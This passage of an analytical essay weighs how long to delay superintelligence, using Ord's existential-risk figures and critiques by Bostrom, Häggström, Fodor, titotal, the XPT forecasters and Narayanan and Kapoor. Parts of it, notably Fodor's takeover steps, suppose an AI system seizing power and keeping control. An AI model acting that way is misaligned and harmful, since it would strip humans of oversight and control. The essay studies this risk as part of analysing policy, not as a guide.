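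Shorter delays are easier to arrange. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches the length of the delay to the political will available: about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company uses its own lead to work on safety. At Ord's 20% and an r of 10%, ten years would raise the chance of success by about 12 percentage points, one to three years by about 2 to 5 points, and two to nine months by about 0.3 to 1.4 points. The shorter delays would help more if they came during the burst of progress that Bostrom expects.

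### Counting the lives of people alive today

So far, the goal has been the survival of humanity. In his paper, Bostrom instead asks when superintelligence should arrive for the good of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, the main harm of waiting is the deaths from disease and old age that a superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day.

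He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failure would kill everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

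(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom represents the 40 years as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which has the same role as background risk in Binder's model and is about 28 times Ord's 0.09%. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a best wait of about eight months, with a launch at nearly 19% risk. Minimising existential risk with the same inputs would instead mean waiting about three decades and launching at less than 1% risk.

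The eight-month wait is probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. His 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people now alive. The 2.5% rate is much higher because it is constant, so it spreads deaths that mostly come late in life evenly over all years. At 0.75%, the best wait would be around ten years, or somewhat less if we include the rise in the group's death rate as it ages.

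A little concern for future generations has a similar effect. One commenter on the paper assumed people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future people. In Bostrom's original formula, with the same 20% and 10%, they could then wait nearly 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than their preferences, although many of them care about what happens after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and the paper does not discuss consent. He complains that Bostrom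 can publish a case for speed and then, when challenged, retreat to saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom has given roughly that answer to other critics. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He said the 97% result shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also argued that governments in practice do much more for their present citizens than for future generations. He had planned to include the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left it for later work that he said might never get done.

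This is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy. It also means that the paper's short delays are not evidence that a long delay would raise existential risk.

### The price of a year

Even people who want to protect the long-term future may accept some extra risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. In another online exchange, one participant considered about 0.1% of existential risk acceptable for each year of delay avoided. Another called this very aggressive, doubting that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to have advanced AI a year earlier, and guessed that societies would accept closer to 0.01%.

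Much of the disagreement arose because the first participant was imagining that the United States was already delaying AI to make it safe, and had included a roughly 1% yearly chance of a shock that might put development in less careful hands. Considering only the trade between extinction risk and a year of benefits, they put the figure at about 0.002%.

How much risk someone would accept to get AI's benefits a year sooner depends on how much they value those benefits, so it can't confirm or correct Ord's 0.09%, which estimates how likely other catastrophes are. The two figures can still be added when deciding how long to wait. If AI risk is currently 20%, someone who would accept a 0.01% risk to avoid a year's delay should still want to wait if AI risk is falling by more than about 0.4% of its current level a year. For someone who would accept 0.1%, it would have to be falling by more than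 about 0.9%.

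## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Critics dispute nearly all of Ord's larger numbers, sometimes by factors of thousands, but not every error matters for delay. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, the break-even rate barely changes, because the risk from AI and the background risk shrink together. An error in only one of those risks can change whether delay raises or lowers total risk.

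| Error in Ord's figures | AI risk | Background risk per year | Break-even rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| Everything ten times too high | 2% | 0.009% | 0.4% |
| Only AI ten times too high | 2% | 0.09% | 4.4% |
| Only background ten times too high | 20% | 0.009% | 0.04% |

An error shared by all of Ord's estimates changes how much a delay matters. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, a ten-year delay raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points on Ord's figures, but by only 1.2 points if all the risks are ten times smaller. The delay would still lower total risk in that case, but it might not be worth its other downsides.

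### What the 10% includes

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird argues that even after years of research, someone could reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude of these estimates. A 10% estimate for AI could be a hundred times too high but at most ten times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Aird also couldn't tell which AI catastrophes the 10% covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual shift to a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. He may have included these in the 10%, thought them negligible or left them out. Aird suspects that several kinds of AI catastrophe contribute substantially to the risk. If so, leaving some out would make the 10% too low.

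This matters less for delay than one might expect. If misuse adds 10 percentage points to the 20% risk, and waiting doesn't reduce that added risk, the break-even rate for the original 20% falls slightly to about 0.3% a year, because the chance of success that background risk could destroy is smaller.

The two catch-all entries also surprised Aird. Ord gives 2% to one of them, which covers five dangers, so they average 0.4% each, four times his figure for nuclear war. Dropping both catch-alls would lower the break-even rate to about 0.15%.

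Ord's estimates may be too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a huge eruption within 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, wants to be humble and says 5%, but the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for dangers that nobody has thought of could easily be too high for the same reason.

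### Much lower estimates for AI and pandemics

Aird (2020) collected rival estimates in a public database. James Fodor, who wrote a critique of *The Precipice* that year, gave some of the lowest. He put the existential risk from unaligned AI over a century at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower.

Fodor's pandemic figure is a product of five steps. He gave a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible, 10% that people could make it this century, and 20% that someone would make and release it. He then gave 10% to the failure of public health measures everywhere and 10% to the failure of medicine:

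0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

Fodor starts from a low figure because a pathogen would have to meet several difficult conditions to cause human extinction. If about 7,000 survivors could rebuild the population, it would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people. It would also have to spread widely in every climate before anyone noticed, and changing one trait of a pathogen often weakens another. Ord cites an experiment that made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, but Fodor points out that none of the ferrets infected that way died.

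For AI, he accepted Ord's 50% chance that people build a system more capable than humans. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further conditions: the system gains the power to take over, it has a reason to, and it either keeps control permanently or causes extinction. He doubted that intelligence alone brings power, since Hitler and Stalin rose by winning people over and capturing existing institutions. He also thought a system might change its goals after taking over, so a bad outcome might not be permanent.

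These are reasonable doubts, but multiplying several probabilities can easily produce a result that is far too low. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage. The stages were probably correlated. Fodor's AI steps may also be correlated, because a system able to take power would probably also be good at keeping it. Fodor said his numbers shouldn't be taken very seriously, and Aird notes that other researchers challenged his inputs for both risks.

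If Fodor is right about both and Ord is right about everything else, the case for a long delay fails. Fodor's figures imply a 0.1% chance that a transition to superintelligence goes wrong, but Ord's catch-all categories keep background risk at almost 0.06% a year. For delay to break even, AI risk would have to fall at a rate of about 57% a year. But someone who thinks Ord is 200 times too pessimistic about AI probably won't trust his catch-all estimates either. Dividing those by 200 as well lowers the break-even rate to about 3.5% a year.

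### Is the background risk wrong?

A participant in an online discussion about pausing AI estimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², about 1.7 million times lower than the 10⁻⁵ that follows from Ord's table. The participant's figure covers only extinction, while Ord's covers every kind of existential catastrophe. The participant thought the existential risk was even lower, partly because another intelligent species might evolve after humans died out. But Ord's definition concerns humanity's own potential, which another species would not save.

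This dispute hardly matters to the question of delaying AI, because nuclear war accounts for only about 1% of Ord's background risk. Even if the risk from nuclear war were zero, the total would still be 0.09% a year.

The choice of estimate matters more for engineered pandemics. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019% a year, a figure Aird also lists. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is about 180 times higher. Using their estimate instead would lower the total background risk to about 0.06% and the break-even rate to about 0.2%.

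Other estimates make delay look worse. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, participants' median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5% for superintelligent AI. Removing AI leaves a background risk of about 0.17% a year. This background risk is nearly twice Ord's and the AI risk is half his, so the break-even rate would be roughly four times as high.

Scott Alexander gave a much higher figure for background risk in an October 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay on the AI pause debate. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, there was a more than 50% chance that humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years. He thought the most likely cause was synthetic biology, followed by a mixture of stagnation, authoritarian rule and falling birth rates.

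A 50% risk over a century is about 0.69% a year. With a 20% risk from AI, the break-even rate is:

0.0069 × 0.8 / 0.2 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8% a year

This is about eight times the rate implied by Ord's figures. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, delaying AI still lowers total risk, but the best length of delay drops from about 31 years to 11.

Alexander's 50% isn't an estimate of existential risk, however. A country can recover from a social collapse like Venezuela's, and perhaps a civilisation can too. If only a tenth of his bad futures were permanent, the background risk would be about 0.05% a year, lower than Ord's. He also expected these problems to take a few generations to become a crisis, which would make the next decade safer than average. He still favoured short, carefully designed pauses.

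### The optimizer's curse

If someone estimates the risk from each of a hundred dangers, makes large errors in both directions and then ranks them, the dangers at the top will tend to be those whose risk the person overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The blogger titotal thinks errors in existential risk estimates are very large, and in June 2026 published a simulation of what happens when people rank such estimates.

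The simulation draws 100 threats at random. Their true risks follow a power law in which the smallest risk is 1 in 10 million and threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. An imaginary researcher then estimates each risk, coming within a factor of 100 of the true value about two-thirds of the time. Over thousands of runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated that the top threat had a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, when its true chance was 0.00002%.

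The size of the overestimate depends on the settings. It is about 1,000-fold with ten threats, which is closer to the length of Ord's list, and about a million-fold with 1,000 threats. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 makes the overestimate about 100 times smaller. It disappears only when several favourable settings are combined, including a strong tendency to underestimate every threat.

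The blogger also mixed 50 well-studied threats with 50 speculative ones. The true risks were distributed the same way in both groups, but the typical error was a factor of 10 for the well-studied threats and 100 for the speculative ones. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times more dangerous than the top well-studied one, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and error alone could in principle produce a gap that large.

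The huge correction depends heavily on the power law. Under that assumption, only 1 threat in 100,000 has a true risk of 1% or more, so a list of 100 threats has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing even one that risky. These odds are built into the model before anyone considers the arguments about AI or pathogens. Under Bayes' rule and the model's assumptions, an estimate of 10% should fall to a median of about 1 in 2.3 million, and an estimate of 1% to about 1 in 2.9 million, so the researcher's work makes almost no difference to the answer.

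The evidence for a power law is also indirect, because it comes mainly from the sizes of events of one kind, such as earthquakes, wars or terrorist attacks, rather than from comparisons between different kinds of threat. The blogger concedes that this is the most likely weak point. If the true risks were instead spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1 in 10 million and certainty, the median correction to a 10% estimate would be about sixfold. But that assumption is too pessimistic, since it gives the threats an average risk of about 6%. Nobody has data that could show which distribution is right, so the simulation is a good reason to distrust the highest estimates in a ranked list but a poor guide to how much to lower them.

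The curse also applies to the estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and the "other" category, which are speculative too and supply 96% of the background risk. If these three estimates and the one for AI are all ten times too high, and the estimates for better-studied risks are correct, the break-even rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.6%. If the four are 100 times too high, it reaches 2%, and at 1,000 times it reaches 16%. At 50,000 times, one year of the remaining background risk would be eight times the entire risk from AI, and no delay could lower total risk. The better-studied estimates would presumably need some correction too, which would make delay look better.

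### A tournament of forecasters

The largest attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead). They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. Nobody would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

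The institute published the results in 2023 in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams gives the figures for pathogens.

| Cause | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
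| All causes | 6% | 1% | 17% |

The figures are medians, and each cause's figure comes from specialists in that cause. The organisers defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000, so the questions left out most permanent dictatorships and collapses. That explains some of the gap between these figures and Ord's, but it makes the experts' nuclear figure, which is more than five times his, more surprising. The pathogen figures are weak evidence, because only seven experts on biological risks completed the final survey. The organisers also kept the pathogen questions out of the team discussions to avoid spreading dangerous ideas.

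Ord's AI risk figure is 26 times the superforecasters', but their break-even rate is less than three times his. If we treat each source's headline AI figure as the risk of the transition and the rest of its total risk as background, the break-even rate is about 0.8% a year for Ord, 1.3% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. These rates are rough because medians from separate questions don't add up exactly. They are also probably too high, because the headline figures include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence.

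The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from general pessimism or optimism, which matters little for whether delay raises or lowers total risk. But the AI estimates differ more than the others in percentage points. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. On the sceptics' view, a long delay would raise total risk unless their background estimates are also far below Ord's.

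Months of argument changed hardly anyone's estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The choice of experts may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

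The wording of a question can change people's estimates enormously. In a survey of college graduates that titotal discusses, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When asked for odds of "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of dying by lightning, the same people gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Experts who had already thought about the question would probably shift less, but nobody knows by how much.

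By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

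That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' view of how soon powerful AI will arrive, and perhaps their low extinction figure, which partly depends on that view. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous such AI would be. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

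### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events or a reliable theory. They say asteroid forecasts have both, while forecasts of extinction by AI have neither and are therefore "feelings dressed up as numbers".

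Even a forecaster with an excellent track record could be exaggerating rare dangers by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell this person reliably from a perfect forecaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on these estimates, and that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that a sensible policy should also work out well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a fair principle for a government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.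 Their objection to the estimates applies just as much to Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and so to the argument that humanity must hurry because waiting is dangerous.

Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. For delay, the estimate still missing is how much AI risk would fall with each year of waiting.
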